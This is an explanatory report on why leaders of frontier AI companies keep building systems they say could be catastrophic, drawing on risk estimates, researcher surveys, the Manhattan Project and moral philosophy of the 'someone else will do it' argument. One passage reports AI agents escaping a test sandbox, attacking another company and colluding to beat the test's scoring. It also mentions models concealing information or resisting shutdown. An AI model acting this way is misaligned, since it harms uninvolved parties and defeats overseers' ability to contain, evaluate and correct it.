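# Why the leaders of AI companies build a technology they say could be catastrophic

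## The question and the three reasons

Several founders and leaders of the handful of companies that train the most capable general-purpose AI systems have said publicly that the technology could kill everyone or permanently end human control over the future. They include Sam Altman of OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT; Dario Amodei of Anthropic, which former OpenAI staff set up in 2021 and which makes the chatbot Claude; Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind; and Elon Musk of xAI. All four are still building these systems, though at least one of them, Amodei, has put the chance of such an outcome at 10 per cent or more.

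Their position became unusually visible in the autumn of 2026, when Anthropic first sold shares to the public. *Anthropic’s S-1 risk factors include human extinction* (Nolan, 2026) reported that Anthropic warned investors in its prospectus, filed on 26 October, that its own technology could pose "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity". Investors still bought 980 million shares at $83 each in November, raising $81.3 billion, according to *Anthropic's prospectus warns of “existential risks to humanity”* (Direct Message News, 2026). Anthropic had said it could spend some of the proceeds on infrastructure to compete with its rivals (*Anthropic files for potentially biggest IPO ever despite CEO's AI risk warning*, The Korea Times, 2026), which would help pay for more of the technology it had warned about.

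Why would someone build a technology they believe could be catastrophic? Leaders of AI companies usually give one of three reasons: that they are the right people to develop it safely, that somebody else will build it if they don't, or that the benefits are worth a large risk.

A frontier lab is a company that trains the most capable general AI models of its day. Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is AI that matches or exceeds people at most intellectual work, and superintelligence is AI far more capable than the best humans in nearly every field. Alignment means making an AI system reliably pursue what its developers and users intend. In this report, catastrophe means human extinction or a permanent loss of human control over the future, so a terrible cyberattack from which societies recover would not count.

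Fears of catastrophe from AGI usually involve recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems do the research that produces more capable AI systems. In the typical version, described in Obsolete's *Is the AI Doomsday Narrative the Product of a Big Tech Conspiracy?*, the first system to rival people in every area improves itself, or its developers scale it up, until it could overpower everyone. Humans then depend on its whims much as animals now depend on ours. If alignment has failed by that point, nobody may be able to correct the mistake. People could also use AI to cause a catastrophe deliberately. According to Gulf News' *Anthropic warns of 'catastrophic AI risks' ahead of $100b IPO*, Anthropic's filing covers both possibilities, mentioning biological weapons and cyberattacks as well as models that might conceal information or resist shutdown.

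### What the leaders say about the size of the risk

Amodei used to estimate the probability of catastrophe but has since become reluctant to. The Hungarian newspaper Népszava, in *„A harmadik verzió, hogy az AI teljesen függetlenül elkezdi irtani az emberiséget”*, reports his estimate as 10 to 25 per cent for a catastrophe on the scale of civilisation. In September 2026, days after the Anthropic researcher Jacob Coxon resigned with a warning about extinction, CNN's Anderson Cooper asked Amodei for a probability. According to NDTV's *Can AI Kill Humans?*, Amodei replied that a flat "10% chance" sounds like a roll of the dice, and that it is more useful to ask which path the industry takes. He said the danger is very low on the right path and could be higher than 10 per cent on the wrong one.

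This is a reasonable way to think, but it leaves out a number. The overall risk is an average of the risks on the two paths, weighted by how likely each path is:

P(catastrophe) = P(right path) × P(catastrophe on the right path) + P(wrong path) × P(catastrophe on the wrong path)

Suppose, with invented figures, that the risk is 1 per cent on the right path and 30 per cent on the wrong one. The total risk is then about 11 per cent if the wrong path has a one-in-three chance, and about 20 per cent if it has a two-in-three chance. Amodei described the risk on each path in words and did not say how likely he thought each path was, so his answer is compatible with both his old estimate and a much lower one.

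The others are vaguer about the risk. Hassabis, Altman and Amodei signed a one-sentence statement in 2023 that ranked extinction from AI with pandemics and nuclear war, according to Down To Earth. Hindustan Times' *Could AI kill humans?* reports that Altman and Musk both said in September 2026 that they agreed with Amodei about slowing down, and NDTV Profit's *Can AI Kill Humans?* lists Hassabis among the supporters of Amodei's proposals. Their support for a slower pace suggests they are worried, but it doesn't show how likely they think a catastrophe is.

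| Leader | Date | Statement | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| Altman | February 2015 | Superhuman machine intelligence is "probably the greatest threat to the continued existence of humanity" | Obsolete |
| Altman | November 2023 | "I actually don't think we're all going to go extinct" | Obsolete |
| Altman | September 2026 | "we need to pace the frontier" (no estimate) | Hindustan Times |
| Amodei | Earlier estimate | 10 to 25 per cent | Népszava |
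| Amodei | September 2026 | "some chance that things will go wrong", though "not all that high" | NDTV |
| Hassabis | 2023 | Signed: "Mitigating the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority" | Down To Earth; wording in Obsolete |
| Hassabis | September 2026 | Supported Amodei's proposals (no estimate) | NDTV Profit |
| Musk | For over a decade | Repeated public warnings that AI threatens human existence | Obsolete |
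| Musk | September 2026 | Agreed with Amodei on slowing down (no estimate) | Hindustan Times |

### What researchers outside the companies think

A survey of AI researchers is the best check on whether only people with AI to sell talk this way. The research group AI Impacts has run it four times since 2016, and collected the latest answers in December 2024 and published them in September 2026. According to Portfolio's *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026), the group sent invitations to 19,874 addresses of researchers who had published at six leading AI venues in 2023, received 2,052 replies, and kept 1,580 after removing people it had invited by mistake.

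The much-quoted question is how likely future AI advances are to cause "human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment of the human species", which is close to catastrophe as defined above. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) reproduces this wording from the 2023 round. In the latest round, the median answer was 10 per cent and the mean about 18, up from 5 and 16.2 a year earlier.

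The researchers' estimates vary widely around the median. Hanania notes in *Which Experts Should You Trust on AI Doom?* that a quarter of respondents said 1 per cent or less, and another quarter said 25 per cent or more, with some as high as 100. He concludes that the field cannot agree on anything, which seems fair about the number itself. There is a bit more agreement that the number isn't negligible, since 51 per cent of respondents put it at 10 per cent or above.

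These figures should be treated with caution. Nine in ten of the people invited did not reply, and those who did may be more or less worried than the rest. The question combines extinction with disempowerment, so the answers don't give a probability for extinction alone. Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks* objected to the framing of the question when the 2023 results came out. Portfolio also mentions another study of more than 4,000 AI researchers, in which only 3 per cent named existential risk as their main concern when they could answer freely. Both findings can be true, because a person can think a disaster has a one-in-ten chance and still worry more about something else. In the AI Impacts survey itself, more respondents were seriously concerned about false information (83 per cent) than about powerful AI with badly set goals (46 per cent).

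The respondents also disagreed about the pace of AI development. When asked which global pace would make them most optimistic, 34 per cent chose faster than now, 34 per cent chose slower, and 29 per cent chose the current speed.

AI Impacts thinks its survey under-represents researchers at frontier labs, because those companies now publish less at the venues from which it drew names. The 10 per cent median therefore comes largely from people who do not work at the companies in question. This weakness in the sample is useful for the question of motive, because it makes the leaders' stated worry look rather ordinary for the field, though it doesn't make them right about the risk.

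### The reasons they give

The wish to be the person who brings AGI safely into the world, combined with trusting oneself more than one's rivals, can be called the hero motive. Leaders rarely state it directly, but it tends to show when they talk about other people. In the CNN interview, Amodei said that if his side goes too slowly, "the wrong people will be in charge of the technology", and that this would make the danger very high. In its prospectus, as quoted in Hindustan Times' *Anthropic’s IPO filing warns of catastrophic AI risks to humanity*, Anthropic describes itself as taking a "different approach from that of a typical company". Down To Earth uses Altman's comparison of the coming technology to a genie that can grant any wish, which everyone would like to control.

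The replacement argument is "if I do not build it, someone else will, so my abstaining changes nothing or makes things worse". That someone else may be a nearby competitor or a laboratory in China. Some who make the argument add that a treaty would not help, because a party to it could cheat in secret. Abstaining changes nothing if a replacement exists, but it makes things worse only if the replacement is more careless or more malign than the person abstaining. The second claim therefore relies on the hero motive. The same reasoning applies on a smaller scale to employees, since a lab can replace a researcher who quits.

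The abundance argument holds that the cures, wealth and longer lives AI could bring justify accepting a large risk, even if only one company in the world could build it. Amodei described these hopes in a 2024 essay, *Machines of Loving Grace*. *The Adolescence of Technology* (Amodei, 2026), a companion piece about the dangers, lists them again as enormous advances in biology, neuroscience and economic development, along with peace and meaningful work. Eric Schmidt, the former chief executive of Google, went further in a 2024 essay on what AI could do for human wealth and well-being, which Obsolete quotes: "Just that possibility itself demands that we pursue it."

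Leaders also give a fourth, more technical reason, which is that nobody can make a dangerous system safe without building one and studying it. Down To Earth compares this to spaceflight, where engineers can do a good deal of safety work on the ground but cannot really test a craft without sending it up. OpenAI calls its version iterative deployment, which means releasing each model, seeing what goes wrong, and learning from it. Down To Earth also compares the approach, less kindly, to walking as close as possible to the edge of a cliff to see what the jump looks like.

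The reasoning depends on the fact that some failures appear only in systems capable enough to produce them. In July 2026, for example, AI agents at OpenAI (programs that carry out long tasks by themselves) got out of their isolated environment during a cybersecurity test and attacked another company, Hugging Face. According to SMARTmania's *Šance na vyhynutí lidstva existuje, tvrdí bývalý výzkumník velkých AI laboratoří*, outside investigators found that some 1,200 agents exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, and that about 700 of them joined the attack, mainly to work out how the test scored them and how to beat it. Weaker agents could not have broken out, so studying them would not have revealed this behaviour. But the test harmed a company that had no part in it.

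The strength of this fourth reason depends on how much of the useful safety work needs the newest and strongest model rather than last year's, and on whether lessons from a system that people can still switch off would hold for one that they can't. People in the field dispute both points. The reason also doesn't establish how fast labs should build, since a lab could build a model, study it for three years and only then build the next. Amodei himself has written that an extra year or two of alignment research before models reach critical levels of capability could greatly reduce the risk.

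### What can count as evidence of motive

The leaders of AI companies may have reasons other than the ones they give, and the obvious one is money. The Korea Times reports that Anthropic's seven founders together own nearly 500 million shares, worth about $40 billion at the offer price. Three kinds of evidence bear on the leaders' actual motives.

Public statements are the easiest to find, but speakers fit them to an audience. The warning in Anthropic's prospectus is a weak sign of sincerity, because securities law requires a company to tell buyers what could go wrong. It is also unclear whether speakers overstate or understate the danger. *AI Safety Is Not A Corporate Plot* (Alexander, 2026) goes through the cynical theories that companies play up the danger to make their products seem powerful or to win rules that shut out competitors. Coxon claims the reverse, that executives soften their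 language for the press and are more frightened in private. When interviewers asked Mary Phuong of Google DeepMind about the marketing theory, she told people to be suspicious of her because a lab pays her.

A warning is harder to explain as promotion if the speaker gave it before having a company to promote. Alexander points to a written record of Amodei debating the risk from superintelligence in October 2013, before either OpenAI or Anthropic existed. Altman's bluntest remarks in the table are also his oldest. Obsolete links his later optimism to the pressures of running a large company, but allows that he may have changed his mind. Even a sincere early warning shows only that the speaker believed in the danger, and a person who believes in it can still build the technology for glory, for money, or to save the world.

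Private papers such as emails, memos and internal slides get closer to the decisions. In 2017 Page Hedley, whom Amodei had hired as OpenAI's policy and ethics adviser, showed the company's executives a presentation on how to avert a "catastrophic" arms race, perhaps through a coalition of labs. Hedley later told the *New Yorker* that Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, kept returning to how the company could raise more money and win. Alexander quotes the episode as evidence that concern about racing was real inside the company, and the slides support that. The account of Brockman is weaker evidence, since it is one man's memory of an argument he lost. People also write emails to persuade, and private papers reach the public mostly through lawsuits, leaks and people with a grievance, so the available record is lopsided.

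Sincerity is hardest to fake when it requires a sacrifice. Daniel Kokotajlo left OpenAI in 2024 and refused to sign a promise not to criticise it, at a possible cost of $2 million in shares, and Coxon probably gave up millions as well. Their decisions are good evidence that both men meant what they said about the risk, but poor evidence of why others stayed, which is the question here. A founder who keeps building makes hardly any such sacrifice, because the same choice that might save the world also makes him very rich. Only a decision in which those two motives conflict, such as whether to turn down money or hand over control, would help distinguish a wish to protect the world from a wish to get rich.

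## Before AI: the atomic bomb and the argument that someone else will do it

Another way to test a stated motive is to see what people do when the reason they gave stops being true. The Manhattan Project, the American-led wartime programme that built the first atomic bombs, offers such a test. AI founders have invited the comparison, as when Altman proposed a "Manhattan Project for AI". Many of the project's scientists joined because they feared that Germany would build the bomb first. By the end of 1944 there was good evidence that Germany would not, and nearly all of them kept working on it.

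### Rotblat and the scientists who stayed

Joseph Rotblat was a Polish physicist who found early in 1939 that uranium atoms release spare neutrons when they split. He worked out that these neutrons could split more atoms in a chain reaction that would take less than a microsecond and cause an enormous explosion. In the National Security Archive's *Interview with Professor Joseph Rotblat*, he recalled trying to push the idea out of his mind, because he thought scientists should not work on weapons of mass destruction. But he worried that German scientists might not have the same scruples. In Secular Solstice's *Joseph Rotblat on the Development of Nuclear Weapons*, he describes asking his former supervisor, Ludwik Wertenstein, for advice. Wertenstein said he would never do such work but left the decision to Rotblat's conscience. War broke out two days after Rotblat got back to Liverpool. Germany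 overran Poland within weeks, and he started work on the bomb.

Rotblat's argument was narrower than "we must get there first". He wanted his side to have a bomb so that it could deter Hitler from using one by threatening to retaliate. In his 1985 essay "Leaving the Bomb Project", he wrote that he never imagined using the weapon, "not even against the Germans" (quoted in Miller, *leaving manhatten project*, 2005). His reason for working on it therefore depended on Germany being likely to get a bomb and on his own side keeping its bomb as a deterrent.

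Both assumptions failed after Rotblat reached Los Alamos, the project's laboratory in New Mexico, early in 1944. *Rotblat Account*, a longer excerpt from the essay, published by the National Museum of Nuclear Science & History, describes a dinner that March at which General Leslie Groves, who ran the project, said its real purpose was to subdue the Soviets. The Soviet Union was then an ally, and thousands of its soldiers were dying every day on the Eastern Front. Rotblat also saw how much effort the bomb took even for the United States, whose resources were intact, and concluded that Germany was very unlikely to build one. He stayed some months in case the Germans found a shortcut. When he learned in late 1944 that they had given up, he asked to leave, and he sailed for Britain on Christmas Eve. According to Holdren's *Retrospective*, Rotblat was the only scientist to leave the project on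 moral grounds once it was clear that Germany would fail.

The reason Rotblat's colleagues gave him most often for staying was curiosity. They wanted to find out whether their calculations were right, and they thought the debate about using the bomb could wait until after the test. Others believed that a bomb would save many American lives by ending the war with Japan quickly, and planned to work against its further use once peace came. Some agreed that the project should have stopped but feared that taking a stand alone would hurt their careers. Rotblat thought that these groups together were a minority, and that most of the scientists were content to let others decide what happened to their work.

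Rotblat was writing forty years later about why other people didn't do what he did, so his account may be unfair to them. The argument about Japan was also serious, and someone who joined to stop Hitler could honestly come to believe it. Still, many of the scientists had begun for one reason and continued for another, and nothing forced them to decide again. Rotblat's own reason was unusual because it implied a point at which he should stop. He didn't claim to be immune to the pressure, and wrote that he could not guarantee he would behave differently if a similar situation arose.

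### Could the bomb ignite the atmosphere?

Some of the project's physicists also worried that a nuclear explosion might kill everyone. Its heat might make nitrogen nuclei in the air fuse, releasing energy that would heat the surrounding air and spread the reaction around the world. Arthur Compton, one of the project's senior physicists, called this the ultimate catastrophe. Inside Science's *The Fear of Setting the Planet on Fire with a Nuclear Weapon* quotes his view that it would be better to accept Nazi slavery than to risk "drawing the final curtain on mankind".

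Compton's remark puts a limit on arguments from fear of a rival. People might eventually have recovered from a Nazi victory, but a burning atmosphere would have killed everyone. If a project could itself cause extinction, the prospect of a rival winning is not enough to justify it, unless the rival would run the same risk or a larger one.

Emil Konopinski, Cloyd Marvin and Edward Teller set out the calculation in a report for Los Alamos. A fire of this kind can spread only if each newly heated region of air produces energy faster than it loses it. The main loss comes from electrons, which take up heat from the nuclei and radiate it away. Most of this energy escapes without heating nearby air, because air is transparent to the radiation. Where the physicists were unsure of a quantity, they chose the value that made the danger look worst. For example, they assumed that nitrogen nuclei react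 essentially whenever they collide, and that every reaction yields 17.7 million electronvolts, near the top of the possible range.

Even on these assumptions, the losses always exceeded the gains. The physicists were worried that the margin narrowed at very high temperatures. But heating enough air to such temperatures would take a bomb with a volume of more than 1,000 cubic metres, far larger than anything they were considering, and at that scale electrons would lose further energy to light through Compton scattering. The report concludes that it is unreasonable to expect the reaction to spread, but adds that the complexity of the argument and the lack of good experimental data make further work "highly desirable".

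Häggström (2025), in *Advanced AI and the ethics of risking everything*, treats that last sentence as a warning that the project ignored when it tested the first bomb in July 1945. This is too simple, because the report is from August 1946, more than a year after the test. The physicists had done enough of the calculation before the test to satisfy themselves. Hans Bethe, who led the theoretical work at Los Alamos, said in a 1991 interview quoted by the Physics Forums user undefined314 that Konopinski's work had shown ignition to be "incredibly impossible" and had settled the question. Häggström is right, however, that the people in charge could not be certain and went ahead anyway.

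A few scientists and officials accepted the remaining risk on behalf of everyone alive. The project was secret, so they could not have asked the public. Häggström thinks the leaders of AI companies are doing something similar without the excuse of secrecy. He argues for collective consent, through elections in which AI risk is a central issue and voters understand it. He doesn't think each person should have to agree, as a patient agrees to an operation, because giving everyone a veto would block any large project.

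Häggström also points out a similarity between the physicists' report and OpenAI's technical report on GPT-4, the model it released in 2023. OpenAI wrote that the model was probably not yet able to copy itself and gather resources on its own, and then called for further research on the risk. But the physicists could calculate an upper limit on the danger from fairly well understood physics, and even their worst case came out safe. Nobody has an equivalent calculation for a highly capable AI system, so an AI company that proceeds is relying on much weaker evidence than the Manhattan Project had.

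### George the chemist

Philosophers took up the replacement argument in the 1970s, using weapons research as their example. Bernard Williams gave the best-known case in *Utilitarianism: For and Against* (1973), a book he wrote with J. J. C. Smart. In the case, a man named George has just finished a doctorate in chemistry. He is in poor health, has small children, and cannot find work. An older chemist offers to get him a job in a laboratory that researches chemical and biological weapons. George opposes such weapons. The older man replies that the job will exist whether George takes it or not, and that if he refuses, it will go to someone without scruples who would pursue the research with greater zeal.

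Utilitarianism, the view that the right act is the one with the best overall consequences, seems to imply that George should take the job, because his family would be better off and the research would go more slowly. Williams thinks this is wrong because each of us is specially responsible for what we do, rather than for what other people do, and a theory that counts only outcomes leaves this out. To follow the theory, George would have to give up a conviction he has built his life around because of what somebody else intends to do. Williams calls this an attack on George's integrity, meaning the connection between his actions and his deepest commitments.

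Williams accepted that other considerations can outweigh integrity. In his companion case, a traveller named Jim comes upon soldiers who are about to shoot twenty people. Their captain offers to free nineteen if Jim shoots one, and Williams supposes the utilitarian is probably right that Jim should accept. But he insists that the soldiers remain responsible for what they do. If Jim refused and the captain said "you leave me with no alternative", the captain would be lying. The same could be said of an AI developer who claims its rivals leave it no choice.

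A founder who uses the replacement argument claims to be in Jim's position, with many lives at stake and a chance to save most of them. But Jim knows exactly what will happen if he refuses, and the people whose lives are at stake are begging him to accept. The founder can only forecast what other companies will do, and nobody has asked most of the people at risk.

The founder's case also differs from George's. George would fill a job that already exists, so the number of people working on the weapons stays the same whether or not he accepts. Someone who starts a new AI company brings in money and staff and adds a competitor, and the rival company usually doesn't disappear. The replacement argument therefore fits an ordinary employee better than a founder.

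### When does abstaining make no difference?

Suppose that only one developer will build a dangerous system. Let q be the probability that someone else builds it if the founder abstains. Building it oneself then lowers the risk of catastrophe only if

risk if the founder builds it < q × risk if someone else builds it

Suppose, using invented figures, that the risk of catastrophe is 10 per cent if the founder builds the system and 15 per cent if a rival does. Building it reduces the risk only if the chance that a rival would otherwise build it is above two in three. A rival who would take five years longer is not a full replacement, because safety researchers could use the extra time.

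So the argument depends heavily on a prediction that may be wrong. *Against racing to AGI* (2025) lists it among the assumptions behind the case for a national race to AGI, and argues that there is no urgent need to race if other countries, such as China, are not planning to build AGI rapidly. Rotblat's experience shows how hard such a prediction can be to check. The Germans had abandoned their project long before he found out that they had, and in the meantime he helped to build the bomb. His mistake was reasonable given what he knew in 1939, when underestimating Germany could have been disastrous. But a developer who relies on such a prediction ought to keep checking it and say what evidence would change their mind.

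The prediction that someone else will do it can also help make itself true. *AI Alignment vs. AI Ethical Treatment* (2025) gives the example of an imaginary company, OpenMind, which mistreats a digital copy of a human mind because it fears that its competitors will otherwise get ahead. If every company reasons this way, together they create the competition they fear, and much of the reason for competing would disappear if they all refused. The paper adds that the leading company has a special duty not to intensify the race. Its restraint would not guarantee anyone else's, but it would be wrong to treat its rivals' plans as fixed when they are partly a reaction to its own.

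### Glover's defence of the argument

Jonathan Glover was much more sympathetic to the replacement argument than Williams was. Glover's *It Makes No Difference Whether or Not I Do It* (1975) considers a scientist who thinks it would be better if nobody worked on chemical weapons, but who takes a job developing them because someone else would do it anyway. Glover judges acts by their consequences, so he thinks we should accept the argument if the scientist's choice really makes no difference to the outcome, however uncomfortable it makes us.

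He argues, though, that people believe they make no difference far more often than is true, partly because they treat a very small harm as no harm. In Glover's example, a hundred armed bandits each plan to steal one villager's lunch, a bowl of a hundred beans. One of them suggests that each bandit instead take a single bean from every bowl. No villager can notice the loss of one bean, so no bandit seems to have harmed anyone, yet all the villagers still go hungry. Glover concludes that each bandit is responsible for his share of the total, which is one lunch. By the same reasoning, an AI researcher who speeds up a race very slightly cannot count that contribution as zero.

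Glover thinks the question "what if everyone did that?" doesn't help much. The scientist can reply that if everyone in exactly his position took the job, nothing would change, because each refusal would only pass the job to someone equally qualified. Glover puts more weight on side effects. A scientist who refuses the job can do something more useful. His refusal may make the field a little less respectable, and he can campaign against it without looking like a hypocrite. If he takes the job and deliberately works slowly, he has to deceive his colleagues for years, and may find it hard to stay honest in the rest of his life.

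Rotblat's career shows how much is missed by judging his departure only on whether the Americans got their bomb. He did not stop the bomb by leaving, and security officials made him promise not to discuss his reasons, so he could hardly have influenced his colleagues at the time. But he moved into medical physics and later helped found the Pugwash Conferences, which brought scientists together to reduce the danger of nuclear war. He and Pugwash shared the 1995 Nobel Peace Prize.

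Side effects are also much larger for some people than for others. Glover remarks that it could matter enormously if somebody like Bertrand Russell refused to go along with the crowd, whereas most people attract little attention. The heads of large AI companies are closer to Russell's position than to an unknown chemist's. If one of them stopped building, investors, governments and other researchers would notice. That doesn't show that stopping would be best, but it makes it hard to believe them when they say that abstaining would change nothing.

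Glover and Williams disagree most about what to do when the side effects are too small to matter. Glover uses the term "Solzhenitsyn principle" for the refusal to be the one who brings about a bad result, after the Russian writer's declaration that lies may rule the world, but not through him. He thinks this refusal can amount to putting one's own moral purity ahead of other people's interests. Williams had already answered a similar charge, that refusing is mere squeamishness. He argued that we judge what is wrong partly through our moral feelings, so we can't set them aside as just unpleasant sensations. Glover replies that we reasonably overrule some of these feelings, such as the guilt an atheist may still feel about missing church.

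Both men have a point, and the founder has more to show on either view. If Williams is right, a founder who thinks the work is wrong needs a better defence than that a rival intends to do it. Glover is far more sympathetic to the replacement argument, but he still requires evidence that somebody would take the founder's place and that the side effects are small. He also admits that people would abuse the argument if it became popular, and suggests, half in jest, that those who accept it should sometimes keep quiet about it. Pomona College's *Making No Difference* (2021) also warns that people would use the argument to rationalise terrible behaviour.

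### Experiments on the excuse

Economists have studied whether people behave worse when they can say that someone else would have done the same. Armin Falk and Nora Szech published a well-known experiment in 2013, with several hundred participants. People deciding alone could take 10 euros and have a laboratory mouse killed, or give up the money and save the mouse. About 46 per cent took the money. Other participants traded in a market, where a seller who made a deal with a buyer earned money and the seller's mouse died. In markets with several buyers and sellers, about 76 per cent of sellers were willing to let a mouse die for 10 euros or less. In the press release, Falk linked the behaviour in markets to the thought "If I don't buy or sell now, someone else will".

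The experiment is weaker evidence for that explanation than it appears. Falk and Szech also tested a market with one buyer and one seller, where no competitor could step in, and about 72 per cent of sellers still accepted a mouse's death for 10 euros or less. So most of the increase occurred even when nobody else could make the trade. Bartling, Fehr and Özdemir later repeated the study and got the same main result. But the traders had made repeated decisions, while people deciding alone had made only one, and additional tests showed that the repetition, rather than the market, eroded moral behaviour. This may be the more worrying result for AI companies, whose leaders repeatedly decide whether to go on.

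Falk, Szech and Thomas Neuber tested responsibility within groups more directly in 2020. In their main condition, eight people decided at the same time whether to accept money, and eight mice died if anyone accepted. If each person had a 46 per cent chance of accepting, as in the earlier experiment, one person's refusal would have a little over a 1 per cent chance of saving the mice, because the other seven would all have to refuse too (0.54 to the power of 7). More people accepted in these groups than when each decided alone about one mouse, and participants' beliefs about whether their own choice would be decisive explained much of the difference.

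Björn Bartling and Yagiz Özdemir studied the excuse that someone else will do it. In the first version of their paper, *The Limits to Moral Erosion in Markets* (2017), they reported that people did not use this excuse when a social norm marked the selfish act as immoral. Without such a norm, people were more inclined to act selfishly if somebody else could take their place. In the published version (2023), they are more cautious, describing their data only as "consistent with the possibility" that a clear norm limits the excuse.

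If that finding holds up, the replacement excuse should be easier to use in an AI company than in George's laboratory. Most people regard developing chemical weapons as wrong, but they don't agree to the same extent about building more capable AI. The researchers in the AI Impacts survey were evenly split between wanting faster and slower progress. A stronger norm against reckless development might make the excuse harder to use.

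These experiments give us a reason to examine the replacement argument more carefully when it favours the person making it. They can't show that the argument is false, because a person who uses "someone else will do it" as an excuse may still be right. They also can't show what a particular founder is thinking. The participants were making small decisions for small sums, had no career or company to protect, and had not spent years studying the danger. Founders also chose their position, whereas the experimenters assigned participants to theirs, so people who find the argument unusually convincing are probably more common among founders.

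## 2010 to 2018: DeepMind, OpenAI and the fear of who would get there first

The replacement argument assumes that someone else would build AGI. When Demis Hassabis, Shane Legg and Mustafa Suleyman founded DeepMind in London in 2010, hardly anyone else was likely to, because most AI researchers thought AGI was too remote to take seriously. Fear of a rival therefore explains little about why they founded it. But Altman, Musk and others launched OpenAI in December 2015 largely because they did not want DeepMind and its new owner, Google, to build AGI first.

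### DeepMind and the terms of its sale

Legg worried about AGI before he co-founded DeepMind. He ended his 2008 doctoral thesis, *Machine Super Intelligence*, by writing that a superintelligent machine would come close to absolute power, and that careful preparation might avert disaster and bring great prosperity. In a 2011 interview with the blogger Alexander Kruel, he called AI his "number 1 risk for this century". He said the chance of human extinction soon after human-level AI might be 5 per cent or 50 per cent, and that he didn't think anybody had a good estimate.

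Legg also told Kruel that there was an even chance of human-level AI by 2028, which may help to explain why he went ahead. If AGI was likely to arrive within a couple of decades, he could either start working on it early or leave it to people who had thought less about the danger. Hassabis's reason was more hopeful. DeepMind's slogan was to solve intelligence and then use it to solve everything else. He has said in interviews that he imagined slowing down near the end, so that scientists could study the system closely before anyone made it stronger. Only a lab with a comfortable lead can do that. DeepMind had almost no competitors in 2010, but each serious one since then has made the plan harder to carry out.

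DeepMind's main early backer, the investor Peter Thiel, had nearly the opposite worry to Legg's. According to *DeepMind and Google*, he contributed £1.4 million of the £2 million that the company raised. In a 2009 talk, Thiel had said his biggest fear was that the Singularity would take too long to come, rather than a robot uprising. The Singularity is the point at which machine intelligence surpasses our own and transforms the world.

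Google bought DeepMind in January 2014 for about $600 million and agreed, as part of the deal, to set up an ethics and safety board to prevent abuse of the technology. *Book review*, which discusses Sebastian Mallaby's biography of Hassabis, *The Infinity Machine*, describes Suleyman as the keenest of DeepMind's leaders to press Google for the board. The founders had the most bargaining power just before they sold, and they used some of it to ask for oversight. That is modest evidence that their concern was real, though the sale also made them rich.

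The board did little to reassure outsiders. Three years after the sale, the Guardian published an article titled *Whatever happened to the DeepMind AI ethics board Google promised?* Musk, an early investor in DeepMind, had tried to stop Google from buying it. Walter Isaacson's 2023 biography of Musk describes a single meeting of a DeepMind safety council, held in 2015 at Musk's rocket company, SpaceX, that convinced him the council was useless. By then Altman had written to him about starting a competitor.

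### "Someone other than Google"

Altman was then running Y Combinator (YC), a firm that funds start-ups. *Elon Musk and OpenAI*, published by Internal Tech Emails, reproduces from court records the message he sent Musk on 25 May 2015. Altman wrote that he had been wondering whether humanity could be stopped from developing AI, and thought the answer was "almost definitely not". If it was going to happen anyway, he wrote, it seemed good for "someone other than Google to do it first". He asked whether YC should start a "Manhattan Project for AI", with a non-profit holding the technology for the world and the staff earning start-up-like pay. The project would obey and "aggressively support" regulation. Musk answered two hours later that it was "Probably worth a conversation".

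The rest of the proposal depends on Altman's claim that nobody could stop AI, but he gave no reasons for it, though he may well have had some. Even if nobody could stop AI for good, it might have been possible to delay it by ten years, and he didn't mention delay. In a blog post a couple of months earlier, he had called on governments to regulate superhuman machine intelligence and hoped that rules would slow down the bad guys and speed up the good ones. So he seems to have thought that regulation could slow some developers down.

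The email also contains a reason to doubt that stopping was hopeless. Altman thought he could recruit many of the "top ~50" researchers. If so few people were that important in 2015, an agreement among them and their few employers would have been far easier to reach than one among all of humanity. It might not have lasted, because universities were training more researchers every year. Neither man proposed such an agreement in these early emails.

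Altman also assumed that it mattered a great deal who was first, and that it would be bad if Google won, though he didn't say what Google would do wrong. He set out what he wanted instead in an email to Musk on 24 June 2015, reproduced in *OpenAI Email Archives (from Musk v. Altman and OpenAI blog)*. The new lab would create the first general AI and use it for "individual empowerment", because a future in which many people had the technology seemed safest. A foundation would own the technology and use it for the good of the world. Where it wasn't obvious what that meant, five people would decide: Altman, Musk, Bill Gates, and the technology billionaires Pierre Omidyar and Dustin Moskovitz. Musk replied, "Agree on all".

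This is an odd way to spread power, because although the five would have had no shareholders to please, nobody outside the project would have chosen them.

Altman and Musk had also been discussing a public letter about regulation. Altman suggested waiting until the lab was under way, then releasing the letter with a message about the constraints the world needed. He may have thought that people would listen more closely to someone who was building AI. But his plan meant adding a competitor before asking for limits on the competition.

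On the day OpenAI launched, Altman told Musk he had heard that DeepMind would make everyone at OpenAI "massive counteroffers", and asked to raise each person's pay by $100,000 to $200,000 a year. Musk had already told Greg Brockman, another co-founder, to announce $1 billion of funding rather than $100 million, so that OpenAI wouldn't sound hopeless compared with Google and Facebook. He promised to cover whatever others didn't give. He actually put in $38 million in the first years, according to OPB's *Jury sides with OpenAI in court battle with Elon Musk* (2026).

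### Many AIs or one

OpenAI's founders publicly explained why they thought another lab could make the world safer. In an interview quoted in Future of Life Institute's *Should AI Be Open*, Musk said that having many AIs was probably better than having a few. Altman said that OpenAI's systems would be open source and usable by everyone, rather than only by Google. In March 2016, Brockman argued that if many agents have about the same capabilities, they can keep any one bad actor in check.

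This assumes that the others can keep up. On 2 January 2016, Musk forwarded his colleagues an email from someone who thought that open-sourcing AI might increase the danger. The email linked to a blog essay about a hard takeoff, in which an AI system goes from roughly human ability to far beyond it very quickly. If that happens, and a safe system is harder to build than an unsafe one, a lab that publishes everything helps whoever has the most computers and the fewest scruples, and others may not have time to respond.

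Ilya Sutskever, a researcher who had left Google to help found OpenAI, didn't dispute this. He wrote that it would make sense for OpenAI to become less open as AI got closer. He said the "Open" in the name meant that everyone should benefit from AI once it existed, and that it was "totally OK to not share the science", though sharing it was useful for recruitment in the meantime. Musk agreed in his reply.

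The case for OpenAI was now quite different. If it kept its most dangerous science to itself, it could not balance DeepMind by giving everyone the same power, so the public would have to trust OpenAI more than it trusted DeepMind. The change came less than a month after a launch at which the founders had promoted openness as a form of safety. They didn't entirely hide the change, since Brockman prepared a similar answer for *Wired* that March.

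Musk was becoming more afraid of DeepMind. In February 2016 he guessed that its chance of creating "a deep mind" would probably pass 10 per cent within two or three years. Sutskever replied that several hard problems remained and that the field lacked key ideas. Three days later Musk wrote that DeepMind was causing him "extreme mental stress", and that it would be very bad news if it won, given its "one mind to rule the world philosophy".

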